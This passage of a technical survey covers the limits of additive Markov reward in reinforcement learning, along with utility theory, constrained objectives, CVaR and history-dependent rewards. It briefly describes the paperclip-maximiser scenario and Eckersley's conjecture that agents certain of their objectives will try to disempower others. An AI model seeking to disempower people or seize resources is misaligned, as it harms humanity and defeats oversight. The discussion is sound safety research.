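Koopmans's axioms apply only to programmes without risk. The person who judges gambles by the expected square root of a discounted total satisfies them all but still strictly prefers the offsetting coin, which guarantees one good period, to the all-or-nothing coin. Epstein (1983) extended Koopmans's postulates to lotteries and obtained stronger results about the form of utility and about impatience than were possible without risk. Multiattribute utility theory shows more directly what additive utility requires under risk.

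Take two periods with outcomes x and y, and choose a reference outcome for each, x₀ and y₀, with u(x₀, y₀) = 0. One coin gives (x, y) or (x₀, y₀), and another gives (x, y₀) or (x₀, y). Both give each period the same chances, so a person who satisfies additive independence is indifferent between them. Equating their expected utilities gives

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y),

which is a sum of one function of x and one function of y. We already know that any such sum makes the coins tie, so additive independence is exactly what an additive utility over lotteries needs.

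Keeney's weaker condition, that a person's ranking of gambles on one period does not depend on the fixed outcome of the other, leaves a little more room. Write u₁(x) for u(x, y₀) and u₂(y) for u(x₀, y). If her ranking of gambles on y is the same for every x, then changing x can only shift and stretch her utility for y, so

u(x, y) = u₁(x) + h(x)u₂(y)

for some positive h(x). The same reasoning with the periods exchanged gives u(x, y) = u₂(y) + k(y)u₁(x). The two expressions agree for all x and y only if (h(x) − 1)/u₁(x) and (k(y) − 1)/u₂(y) both equal the same constant K. Substituting that back in leaves

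u(x, y) = u₁(x) + u₂(y) + K u₁(x)u₂(y).

If K is zero, this is the additive form. Otherwise it is the multiplicative form, so called because 1 + Ku is the product of 1 + Ku₁ and 1 + Ku₂.

The sign of K determines how she ranks the two coins. Suppose that, relative to the bad outcome, a good first period is worth 10 and a good second period is worth 9.

| K | Two good periods | All-or-nothing coin | Offsetting coin |
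|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 14.5 | 7.25 | 9.5 |
| 0 | 19 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| +0.05 | 23.5 | 11.75 | 9.5 |

The coins differ by ½ × K × 10 × 9, so she is averse to correlation if K is negative and likes it if K is positive. Bacchus and Grove's agent values health at 2, wealth at 1 and both together at 5, so its K is 1. Scott Richard, in his 1975 paper on multivariate risk aversion, called the form with a negative K "negative multiplicative".

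Exponential utility of a return is a familiar case. If the two periods contribute w₁ and w₂ to the return, then 1 − e^(−α(w₁ + w₂)) equals U₁ + U₂ − U₁U₂, where U₁ = 1 − e^(−αw₁) and U₂ = 1 − e^(−αw₂). The coefficient K on U₁U₂ is −1, so an agent with this utility is correlation-averse.

The multiplicative form still cannot express every preference people might have. Someone with this kind of utility ranks second-period gambles the same way whatever happened in the first period, so she cannot choose a sure 4 after a bad period but gamble after a good one. With more than two periods, 1 + Ku is a product with one factor for each period, and without discounting the order of the factors doesn't matter. A farmer with this utility could count two failed harvests as more than twice as bad as one, but she could not count two failures in a row as worse than two failures ten years apart, even though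 consecutive failures may be what ruins her.

### Recursive utility

In the discounted model, the curvature of u determines both how much a person dislikes gambling on one period's consumption and how much she dislikes predictable changes in consumption over time. The model therefore can't represent someone who hates gambling but doesn't mind predictable changes, because that would require two different curves.

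Economists usually provide them with recursive utility, which values a programme by combining today's consumption with the value of everything that follows:

V(now) = W(consumption now, value of the rest).

Becker and Boyd explain that this requires only weak separability between present and future, and that it lets impatience depend on the consumption path, as it does for the woman whose patience varies with her fortunes. David Kreps and Evan Porteus introduced a version for risky choices in 1978, which Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed in 1989. In this version, the second entry in W is a certainty equivalent, the sure value that the person finds as good as the gamble over what follows. The curvature of W determines her attitude to variation over time, and the certainty equivalent determines her attitude to risk. The Epstein–Zin form reduces to a discounted sum if the two curvatures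 match.

For example, suppose W adds current consumption to 0.9 times the value of the rest, and her certainty equivalent of a gamble is the square of its expected square root. If she tosses each coin before the first period, the offsetting coin is worth about 9.5 to her and the all-or-nothing coin is worth 4.75. She is therefore correlation-averse, even though the additive W makes her indifferent to sure variation in consumption.

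The drawback is that she cares when she learns the result of a gamble, even if she can do nothing with the news. Suppose her first period is certain to bring 10, and a fair coin decides whether the second brings 10 or 0. If she tosses the coin now, she faces an even chance of a programme worth 19 or one worth 10, and her certainty equivalent is about 14.1. If she tosses it just before the second period, the gamble is worth 2.5 at that point, and the whole programme is worth 10 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 12.25. She would give up nearly two units to learn the result early. Both arrangements have the same chances of the same consumption sequences, so any expected utility over sequences, additive or not, values them equally.

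Some people do want to know the worst as soon as possible, so this isn't absurd. But the particular link that Epstein–Zin preferences impose between attitudes to risk, time and news may be wrong. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) describe an experiment that compared the premium people put on the timing of news with the premium the model predicted for them. The correlation was negative, and the experimenters concluded that the model's assumptions were inconsistent with their results.

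Kubler and his co-authors discuss an alternative that takes a certainty equivalent for each period's consumption and then applies a utility for sure sequences. *Nonrecursive separation of risk and time preferences*, by Fahrenwaldt, Jensen and Steffensen, also combines certainty equivalents of consumption. Both approaches separate attitudes to risk and time, but both can make a person depart from her own earlier plan. Neither captures correlation aversion, because the two coins give each period the same chances, so each period has the same certainty equivalent under either coin and the coins tie again. Separating these attitudes is therefore not enough to break the tie. Recursive utility breaks it by applying the risk attitude to the value of everything still to come, where good and bad periods have already combined.

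### When a reward expresses a task

A designer may be able to avoid these problems by choosing better reward values, depending on what she wants them to achieve. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider two definitions of a task.

If a task is defined as a single desired policy, additive discounted reward can express almost any task. The designer gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes in the current state, and 0 otherwise, which makes the policy optimal. This works for every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate regard the question as "rather trivial" on this definition. The designer also has to know the right behaviour before she can write the reward.

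They therefore define a task as an ordering of policies, and a reward expresses the task if it ranks every policy in the same order. They use the full ordering because an agent rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, as in most robotics problems, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that the agent might learn.

This standard is demanding because a reward that ranks two terrible policies in the wrong order fails it, even if no agent would ever settle on either. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent would lose, at worst, by pursuing the closest available reward. An impossibility result about orderings therefore shows that no reward expresses the preferences perfectly, but one may still approximate them well.

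### Transforming the return

Economists make an agent cautious by applying a concave function to its original utility. Such an agent may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 or nothing with equal probability, though the gamble has the higher average. Skalse and Abate ask whether rewards can produce the same caution, that is, whether there is a second reward R₂ whose return G₂ is a concave function of the original return G₁.

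Their theorem rules this out for a discount factor of at least 0.5. If two rewards on the same states and actions rank all trajectories alike, then

G₁ = bG₂ + a

for some constant a and some positive b. Changing the scale and adding a constant does not affect any comparison of expected values, so both rewards also rank all gambles and all policies alike. Once the designer has fixed how the agent ranks sure courses of events, she has fixed its attitude to risk too, and no Markov reward lets her change one without the other.

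A short argument shows why the theorem holds. Scale R₁ so that its worst step has reward 0 and its best step has reward 1, and suppose R₂ gives those steps rewards p and q. Along any trajectory containing only these steps, G₂ is p/(1 − γ) + (q − p)G₁, so the relation holds automatically. Now take any other step, with reward m under R₁. Repeating it forever gives a return of m/(1 − γ). If γ is at least 0.5, some sequence of best and worst steps has the same return. (When γ = 0.5, the binary digits of m give that sequence.) The two trajectories tie under R₁, so they must also tie under R₂, which means R₂ must give the step a reward of p + (q − p)m.

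If γ is below 0.5, the possible returns from sequences of best and worst steps have gaps between them, and the argument fails. Skalse and Abate say it is unclear whether their condition on γ is necessary, but an example shows that they could not drop it altogether. Suppose γ is 0.1 and three actions have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 under one reward function and 0, 0.6 and 1 under another. Under both functions, the first step at which two trajectories differ determines which is better, just as the first differing digit determines which of two decimals is larger. Both functions therefore give the same ranking of trajectories, yet rescaling one function's returns and adding a constant does not give the other's. This hardly matters in practice, because designers typically set γ to 0.9 or more.

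Skalse and Abate deduce that no reward has a return equal to an exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility of the original return. To check this with the two coins, suppose each of two periods pays 10 or 0, γ is 0.9, and later rewards add 1 to the return in every case. Two good periods then give a return of 20, two bad periods give 1, and the mixed sequences give 11 and 10. In any discounted sum of Markov rewards, the values of the all-good and all-bad sequences must have the same total as the values of the two mixed sequences.

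| Utility of the return G | Returns of 20 and 1 | Returns of 11 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| G | 21 | 21 |
| √G | 5.47 | 6.48 |
| ln G | 3.00 | 4.70 |
| G − 0.01G² | 16.99 | 18.79 |
| 1 − e^(−0.1G) | 0.96 | 1.30 |

Every curve in the table that bends downwards breaks the equality for any discount factor between 0 and 1. The theorem shows that the designer also cannot avoid this by using a less familiar curve that keeps the ranking of sure trajectories.

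Skalse and Abate offer a different intuition, based on the fact that a discounted sum of Markov rewards can always be maximised by a stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state. A risk-averse agent may need to know how much it has already collected to decide whether to gamble, and a stationary policy can't use that information. This explains the square root well but not exponential utility, under which past winnings don't affect the agent's attitude to a gamble. With exponential utility, the problem comes from discounting. If α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the agent prefers a sure 4 now to an even chance of 10 or 0. Ten steps later, the same stakes count for about a third as much, which makes the agent closer to risk-neutral, so it gambles. Its choice therefore depends on the time as well as the state.

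The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate describe an exception when only the possible sequences are considered. In a tree-shaped environment, the agent never returns to an earlier state until it reaches a leaf, where it stays and receives no more reward. Each state then has only one history, so a reward that depends on the state can also depend on the past. In such an environment, a Markov reward could express the preferences of the person with the square root. The reward for a good second period would be 3.33 in the state that follows a bad first period and 1.33 in the state that follows a good one. Discounted by 0.9, these become the 3.00 and 1.20 that she needs.

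Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight because the designer would have to know the environment in detail, and the same reward would produce different behaviour in other environments. This is a fair objection to writing such a reward by hand. It is weaker if the agent can keep a record of the past itself, since adding that record to the state turns many environments into something like a tree.

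They prove similar limits for other tasks. A reward can stand in for a combination of several rewards only if the combination is a weighted sum. They also consider modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as "You should always be able to return to the start state". No single reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task does not really depend on the environment. In any given environment, though, the designer can work out which states allow a return and penalise the others. An instruction to avoid states from which an unsafe state is easy to reach is also modal. If an agent trained in a flawed simulation, this instruction might protect it better than a penalty on the unsafe states alone. Replacing the sum with something else would not remove the limit on modal tasks, because it arises from the fact that an ordinary reward does not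 depend on how the environment works.

### Policies that no Markov reward can single out

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) earlier looked for individual tasks that rewards cannot express. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies or a partial ordering of trajectories, and proved that for each type, some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express.

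Their clearest example has two states and two actions, and the agent should choose a different action in each state. Either way of assigning the actions is acceptable. If the agent's actions do not affect how often it visits each state, the value of a policy is a number for its choice in the first state plus a number for its choice in the second. The two acceptable policies together use the same four numbers as the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same total value. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the other two must be optimal as well. The two coins tied for the same reason, with periods in place of states.

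In another of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Its state records only its position. Four policies meet the requirement, and no Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy.

Some failures of this kind seem harmless. In one of the environments that Abel and colleagues describe, the designer wants one policy to beat another that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches, and no reward can separate the two. Some failures also depend on how strictly one reads the task. If the acceptable policies must all be exactly optimal, no reward can make three of the four policies in the two-state example optimal while excluding the one that uses action 2 in both states. If they only have to beat the rejected policy, a lower reward for action 2 in each state is enough. The task of using each action once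 fails on the looser reading too, because the two acceptable policies have the same total value as the two rejected ones and so cannot both beat them.

Abel and colleagues prove that no reward can express some tasks, even if the designer can also choose the discount factor, or can also choose how actions lead from state to state. They also show that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them, so the designer generally has to know where her agent will operate.

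To see how common such tasks are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward that could express them, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They caution that these trends probably depend on the environments they chose. The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks also arise outside contrived cases, but it doesn't show how many reasonable tasks are inexpressible, because a random set of policies is a poor model of what a person might want.

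Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. They tested it on a grid of four squares by three, with a goal in one square and a fire in another, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies are very cautious. Next to the fire, the agent steers in a safe direction and waits for a slip to carry it towards the goal. In 50 training runs, the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire did not reliably produce this behaviour, whereas the method's reward did. An ordinary Markov reward could express this caution because the agent's position was enough to determine when to be careful.

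## The case for keeping catastrophe out of the sum

Some researchers doubt that designers should rely on a well-chosen reward when the danger is serious. If a single reward gives disaster a finite penalty, enough ordinary gains can always justify a slightly higher chance of disaster. These researchers would rather handle disaster separately, by limiting its probability, by giving its avoidance priority over everything else, or by judging a policy on its worst cases.

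### Several rewards instead of one

Vamplew and colleagues want an agent to receive a list of rewards, one for each thing that matters, and a utility function that determines how the agent trades them off. Their main concern is safety. *Reward is enough* imagines an agent that earns 1 for every round pebble it collects and ends up learning about tides, using tools and building a corporation. Silver and his co-authors offer this as an example of how much intelligence a simple reward could produce. The example reminds Vamplew and colleagues of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

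A defender of the sum can reply that the designer should have added terms for the other things she cares about. But fixed weights on those terms may rule out the best compromise. Suppose the can-collecting robot has three policies.

| Policy | Cans | Battery reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |
| Idle | 0 | 10 |

With a weight of w on cans and 1 − w on the reserve, the reckless policy scores 10w, the idle policy scores 10(1 − w), and the balanced policy scores 4 whatever w is. Either the reckless or the idle policy always scores at least 5, so no weights make the robot choose the balanced one. A designer who wants as many cans as possible with a reserve of at least 3 would choose the balanced policy from this list.

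However, if the robot tosses a coin each day between the reckless and idle policies, it averages 5 cans and a reserve of 5, which beats the balanced policy on both counts, but it has no reserve on half the days. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, distinguish two ways of judging this. The expected scalarised return scores each run and then averages the scores. The scalarised expected return averages each reward over the runs and then scores the averages. Suppose the score is the number of cans if the reserve is at least 3, and 0 otherwise. Scoring each day and then averaging gives the balanced policy 4 and the coin toss 0, while averaging first gives them 4 and 5.

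If the designer scores each day, her preferences still have an expected-utility form, and she can give the robot the score as a single reward at the end of the day. Vamplew and colleagues object that the robot would learn slowly from infrequent rewards. It would also need a record of what it had collected so far, and they see no reason to give it that record without letting it use the separate rewards directly. These objections are practical and don't rule out a single reward. If she instead scores the averages, an agent that receives only the combined reward cannot pursue her objective.

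The probability of disaster is the average of a number that is 1 when disaster happens and 0 when it does not, so a limit on that probability is a limit on an average. Such a limit therefore conflicts with expected-utility theory in a way that a requirement on each run does not.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley also expect an agent with separate rewards to explain itself better. It could report, for example, that going left took a few seconds longer but halved the chance of hitting someone. They admit that learning from several rewards usually takes more computation. When they presented their work in 2015, Sutton told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". A commenter on their post asked what the approach adds beyond splitting the reward into channels. For avoiding catastrophe, the answer depends on the utility function, since an agent that adds up its separate rewards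 is no more cautious than one with a single reward.

### Limits and priorities

In a constrained decision process, the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of a main reward while keeping the expected sum of each additional reward at or above a threshold. To limit the chance of disaster to 1%, a designer can add a reward that is −1 when the disaster happens and 0 otherwise, with a threshold of −0.01. The expected sum of this reward is minus the probability of disaster, provided the disaster can happen only once and the designer does not discount the reward. With discounting, a disaster in the distant future hardly counts towards the limit.

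Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, suggests that most problems are easiest to specify with several objectives. One of his examples is a government that wants to slow the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive. He then asks whether a single reward could replace the separate objectives. In his test case, an agent starts on the left or the right, and only its first step counts. If it starts on the left, it can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 of the main reward and −1 of the second. If it starts on the right, it has to stay there and earns 1 of each. The expected value of the second reward must be at least 0. If the agent has an 80% chance of starting on the left, its options are as follows.

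| What it does on the left | Main reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always stays | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Moves 25% of the time | 0.4 | 0 |
| Always moves | 1 | −0.6 |

The best policy within the limit is to move 25% of the time. An ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, but here the agent would lose half of its main reward if it never randomised. How often it should move also depends on the chance of starting on the left. If that chance were 60%, the agent should move two-thirds of the time.

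The obvious way to get a single reward is to add λ times the second reward to the main one. Moving is then worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0, so the agent always moves if λ is below 1 and always stays if λ is above 1. If λ is 1, moving 25% of the time is optimal, but so is always moving, which breaks the limit. Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems with such constraints.

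He still thinks researchers should concentrate on methods for single rewards, because they can reuse those methods here. An algorithm can improve the policy gradually for the current λ while adjusting λ more quickly, raising it when the policy breaks the limit and lowering it when the policy is well within it. Randomising may be harder to accept in a self-driving car, where somebody has to account for each decision. With one constraint, the agent never needs to randomise in more than one state. But if the designer forbids randomising, even deciding whether any policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large problem.

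Constrained problems belong to a larger class, in which the goal is a convex function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that rewards which depend only on the current state and action cannot, in general, express these goals.

A lexicographic objective ranks policies by the expected sum of one reward and uses a second reward only to break ties. Skalse and Abate treat both lexicographic and constrained objectives as rankings of all policies. For the constrained objective, they rank every policy that meets the threshold above every policy that misses it, and rank those that miss it by how close they come. They prove that if a single Markov reward gives the same ranking as an objective built from several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too.

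This follows because a policy's value, under any reward, is the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state, multiplied by the reward for that action and added up. If the objective depends only on two expected sums, the single reward must rank two policies equally whenever both sums agree. The value and both sums are linear functions of the visit counts, and a linear function that changes only when one of two others does must be a weighted sum of those two, plus a constant. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about social choice. Roughly, if a group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs.

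Lexicographic and constrained objectives therefore have no equivalent single reward, except in degenerate cases such as a constraint that every policy meets. The theorem is about the ranking of all policies, so a single reward with a large enough penalty may still have the same best policy as a strict priority.

### What a limit on risk gives up

Suppose a designer allows at most a 1% chance of disaster. She can choose a careful policy or a bold one, or she can toss a fair coin to decide between one of these and an idle policy that earns nothing and carries no risk.

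| Policy | Reward | Chance of disaster | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 0% | Yes |
| Bold | 10 | 2% | No |
| Half careful, half idle | 2.5 | 0% | Yes |
| Half bold, half idle | 5 | 1% | Yes |

She prefers careful to bold, but she prefers the half-bold, half-idle mixture to the half-careful, half-idle one. This violates the independence axiom, which requires her to prefer the half-careful mixture because the idle half is the same in both.

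The limit also violates continuity. If we add a second riskless policy with a reward of 6, she ranks it above careful and ranks bold last. Continuity then requires some mixture of the new policy and bold to be exactly as good as careful. Mixtures that are at most half bold earn between 6 and 8, so they are all better than careful. Any mixture with more bold breaks the limit and is worse than careful, so no mixture is exactly as good.

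Bowling and colleagues give an example with two actions, L and R, whose combinations produce four histories. The history LL breaks the limit, so it ranks below an even mixture of RL and RR, which meets it. When they mix each option equally with RR, which meets the limit with room to spare, both new mixtures meet the limit and the one containing LL has the higher reward, so the ranking reverses. (Their separate example for continuity cannot be right as printed, because it has RR breaking the limit, which contradicts this one.) They conclude that constrained problems "do not always respect our notion of 'goals and purposes'".

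Szepesvári uses the same kind of objective as evidence against the reward hypothesis, so part of this dispute is about what to call a goal. But there is also a substantive objection to the designer's preferences, which is that they can lead her to abandon her own plan. Suppose she will toss the coin first and, if it lands heads, run either the careful or the bold policy. Before the toss, she plans to run the bold one. Once the coin lands heads, the bold policy has a 2% risk, so if she applies her limit again, she switches to the careful one. If her preferences satisfied independence, she would have kept to her plan.

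She can reply that the limit applies to the whole plan, so she has no reason to apply it again after the toss. This is a good answer for a regulator who licenses a thousand robots and accepts ten expected accidents. If half the robots stand idle, the other half can run the bold policy and the expected number is still ten. The answer is weaker if the disaster could happen only once and would affect everybody. Once the coin has landed heads, everybody faces a 2% risk, and it is hard to see why that should be acceptable just because the coin could have landed tails.

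A strict priority avoids the reversal. Mixing two policies equally with the same third policy halves the differences between them in risk and reward but does not change their direction, so a lexicographic ranking satisfies independence. It violates only the continuity axiom, which, as Bowling and colleagues note, Hausner had already dropped in 1953 to extend expected utility to several dimensions. But the main reward then matters only when two policies have exactly the same risk. If almost every useful action changes the risk slightly, the agent will do very little except avoid disaster.

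### Leaving some comparisons open

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, would give up completeness instead. He argues that machines making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes, partly because fixed weights on different goals can fail when circumstances change. For example, a designer might add total and average well-being using weights that seem sensible for today's population. If technology later allows a much larger population, total well-being may become so large that the average hardly affects the choice.

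Eckersley's main argument comes from population ethics. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six troubling implications. Proofs of this kind show that plausible principles lead to a cycle, in which A must be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. An agent could avoid the contradiction by leaving some of these comparisons undecided, but Eckersley shows that it must leave at least two undecided, because accepting any two would settle the third by transitivity. The agent could also assign probabilities to which outcome is better, but with a cycle of three it would then have at least a one-third chance of violating one of the principles.

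An agent that cannot rank its options might do nothing, choose at random or ask a person for help, and Eckersley considers none of these ideal. His argument also applies to conflicts that have nothing to do with catastrophe. He does conjecture, without offering a proof, that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, whereas uncertain agents will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Uncertainty may also be dangerous if the agent stops to ask for help while a disaster is approaching.

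### The average of the worst cases

A designer can also keep a single reward but judge each policy by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in a given fraction of the worst cases. Suppose a gamble pays 10 but loses 1,000 with a probability of 0.1%. Its mean is 8.99. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 0.1% in which it loses and another 4.9% in which it pays 10, so its CVaR at 5% is

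[0.001 × (−1,000) + 0.049 × 10] / 0.05 = −10.2.

An agent that maximises the mean accepts this gamble, while one that maximises CVaR would rather have nothing.

Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, which they revised in 2026, call the same quantity "average value at risk" and define it for costs. If α is the fraction of worst cases, it is the minimum over all numbers η of

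η + (1/α) × E[(cost − η)₊],

where the subscript means that only costs above η count, and only by the amount of the excess. For the gamble, the best η is −10, because a payment of 10 is a cost of −10. The expected excess is 0.001 × 1,010 = 1.01. Dividing by 0.05 makes it 20.2, which gives a cost of 10.2.

If p is the probability of the loss, the gamble's mean is 10 − 1,010p. As long as p is no more than 5%, its CVaR is 10 − 20,200p, because dividing by 0.05 multiplies the p term by 20.

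| Probability of losing 1,000 | Mean | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 9.999 | 9.98 |
| 0.1% | 8.99 | −10.2 |
| 5% | −40.5 | −1,000 |
| 50% | −495 | −1,000 |

For rare disasters, CVaR at 5% has the same effect as multiplying the disaster's probability by 20. If the disaster is rare enough, the agent still almost ignores it, and would choose the one-in-a-million gamble over a sure 9.9. The agent is also indifferent between a 5% and a 50% chance of losing 1,000, because the worst 5% of cases are all losses either way.

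A smaller fraction makes the agent more sensitive to rare disasters. At 0.1% the multiplier is 1,000, and the one-in-a-million gamble has a CVaR of about 8.99. Ruszczyński and Zhang also describe a worst-case measure, which values the gamble at −1,000 however unlikely the loss is. They say theorists rarely use it because it is so conservative.

CVaR does express correlation aversion when it is applied to the whole return. In the worst 5% of cases, the offsetting coin is worth 9 and the all-or-nothing coin is worth 0, so the agent prefers the offsetting coin. But CVaR violates independence. At the 5% level, the agent prefers a sure 0 to the gamble with a 0.1% chance of loss. If we mix each option equally with a sure loss of 1,000, the worst 5% of cases all come from that shared loss, so the agent becomes indifferent.

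### Keeping to a cautious plan

An agent that maximises the CVaR of its whole return may also abandon its own plans. Suppose a farmer has a 10% chance of a drought and gains 10 if there is none. In a drought, she can sell her herd and lose 30, or keep it and face a 10% chance of losing 100 and a 90% chance of losing nothing. She judges her options by CVaR at 5%.

| When she decides | Sell in a drought | Keep the herd in a drought |
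|---|---|---|
| Before the season | −30 | −20 |
| Once the drought has begun | −30 | −100 |

Before the season, the worst 5% of cases are the worse half of all droughts. If she keeps the herd, she loses 100 in a fifth of those cases and nothing in the rest, an average of −20, so she plans to keep it. Once a drought has begun, the worst 5% of cases are all losses of 100, so she sells. Her plan already allowed for a drought, but its arrival changed which cases count as the worst.

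Nested risk measures prevent this by working backwards. The farmer first works out that she would sell in a drought, at a value of −30. She then uses −30 as the value of a drought and takes the CVaR of a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of −30, which is also −30. She plans to sell if there is a drought, and she follows that plan when one comes. Ruszczyński and Zhang define time consistency as follows. If two courses of action have the same immediate outcome, and one will be judged at least as good as the other from the next step onwards whatever happens, it must be judged at least as good now. Given a few basic conditions, only nested measures satisfy this.

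Nesting can make an agent far more cautious than its 5% level suggests. Before the season, keeping the herd carries a 1% chance of losing 100, but the nested measure values it at −100, as if the loss were certain. The value also depends on when the agent learns what will happen. Suppose the one-in-a-million loss requires two accidents in succession, each with a probability of one in a thousand. If the agent learns about both at once, the gamble is worth 9.98. If it learns about one and then the other, the measure multiplies each accident's probability by 20, and the gamble is worth about 9.60. Recursive utility also depends on this timing.

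In return, a nested measure lets the agent use dynamic programming, and in Ruszczyński and Zhang's version its best action depends only on the current state. Maximising the CVaR of the whole return generally requires a state that also tracks past rewards. But a nested measure adds past losses equally to every option, so they cannot make the agent more careful. If two failed harvests would ruin the farmer, the state must still record the first failure.

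Learning a nested measure from experience is also difficult, because most risk measures are not simple averages that an agent can estimate from one observed outcome at a time. Ruszczyński and Zhang propose measures that are easier to estimate. For one of them, the agent repeatedly samples a small number N of possible next states and averages the worst results. With N = 2, a disaster with probability 0.1% counts almost as if it had probability 0.2%, so the gamble that loses 1,000 is worth about 7.98. This penalty is much milder than that of CVaR at 5%. Their upper bound on how much the agent loses while learning still contains the factor N^(H−1), where H is the number of steps. That factor is 512 for two samples and ten steps, though the actual loss may be much smaller than the bound.

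## Whether letting rewards depend on the past removes the limit

A Markov reward can reflect the farmer's fear of two failed harvests in a row only if the state includes the last harvest. A defender of additive reward can say that the designer should include it, but the critics' impossibility results apply to states fixed in advance. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether the designer may add a record of the past to the state, and partly about the drawbacks of doing so.

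### Recording the first period

The designer can give an agent the preferences of the person with the square root by splitting the second-period state in two, one state for after a good first period and one for after a bad one. A good first period earns √10 = 3.16. A good second period earns √19 − √10 = 1.20 in the first of the new states and √9 = 3.00 in the second. If the learner discounts at 0.9, these rewards are divided by 0.9 to give 1.33 and 3.33. The offsetting coin is then worth ½ × 3.16 + ½ × 0.9 × 3.33 = 3.08, and the all-or-nothing coin is worth ½ × (3.16 + 0.9 × 1.33) = 2.18, which match the person's own scores. These rewards are Markov because each depends only on the current state and what happens in it. They are also the history-dependent rewards that Bowling and colleagues define as changes in utility, with the relevant history moved into the state.

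The agent has to see the record as well. With the record, it prefers a sure 4 to an even chance of 10 or 0 only after a bad first period, as the person does. If the designer alone can see the record, and good and bad first periods are equally likely, the sure 4 brings the agent an average reward of 1.21 (before any division by 0.9) and the gamble brings 1.05, so the agent takes the sure 4 every time.

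With more periods, the state has to contain the discounted total so far, w, and the number of steps taken, t. For a utility function f, the reward for receiving r is

[f(w + γᵗr) − f(w)] / γᵗ.

This can make late rewards large. The person with the square root needs a reward of 9.07 for the first good period if 20 bad periods come before it, compared with 3.16 if none do.

Adding a record of the past to the state also removes some of the failures that Abel and his colleagues found. In one of their examples, an agent should always move in the same direction across a grid. If the state records the agent's first move, a reward of 1 for repeating that move is enough. Bowling and colleagues note that follow-up work in 2022 used a simple construction of this kind to resolve the similar example with two states and two actions.

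### How much of the past the state needs

The designer could record the full history in the state, but *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* points out that the state then grows with the number of steps, which makes dynamic programming increasingly difficult. If each of 20 periods is worth either 10 or 0, there are more than a million possible histories.

A running total may be much shorter than the complete history. Without discounting, 20 such periods have only 21 possible totals. With a discount factor of 0.9, though, no two of the million sequences have the same total. (A tie would require 9/10 to be a root of a nonzero polynomial whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1, which is impossible.) The exact discounted total therefore contains as much information as the complete history, so in practice the designer would have to round it.

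*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* defines two histories as equivalent if they end in the same environment state and the agent ranks all future policies the same way after either. Treating each group of equivalent histories as a single state makes the agent's preferences depend only on the current state. The farmer needs only three groups: her last harvest succeeded, her last harvest failed, or she is already ruined. Other preferences can require infinitely many groups, even in an environment with finitely many states.

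*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences* uses a stricter test. Two histories are equivalent only if they end in the same state, any given plan is equally good after either, and they remain equivalent whatever happens next. The paper proves that, under its axioms, grouping histories this way gives the smallest memory needed to evaluate the preferences step by step. The preferences determine what to record, so the designer does not have to guess beforehand that it is wealth or habit, although the smallest memory may still be large.

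### A multiplier instead of a memory

A designer can sometimes avoid adding memory by giving each step two numbers instead of one. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, each step t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t), and the value of a course of events is

u(t, then the rest) = r(t) + m(t) × u(the rest).

Under memorylessness, an agent's preferences over what follows a step are the same with or without that step. These preferences determine utility except for its zero point and unit, so the step can only shift and stretch the utility of what follows. The shift is the reward and the stretch is the multiplier. Earlier steps therefore change the size of the utility differences between later options but not which option is better, and as long as the values converge, some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

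*Rethinking the Discount Factor* derives nearly the same form and describes the multiplier as a discount that varies with the state and action. Its motivating example is an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three paths. The agent can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and routes that switch paths have their own utilities. With one state per path and a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and the switching routes give the low path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. No other fixed discount factor works either, although the original utilities do not seem irrational.

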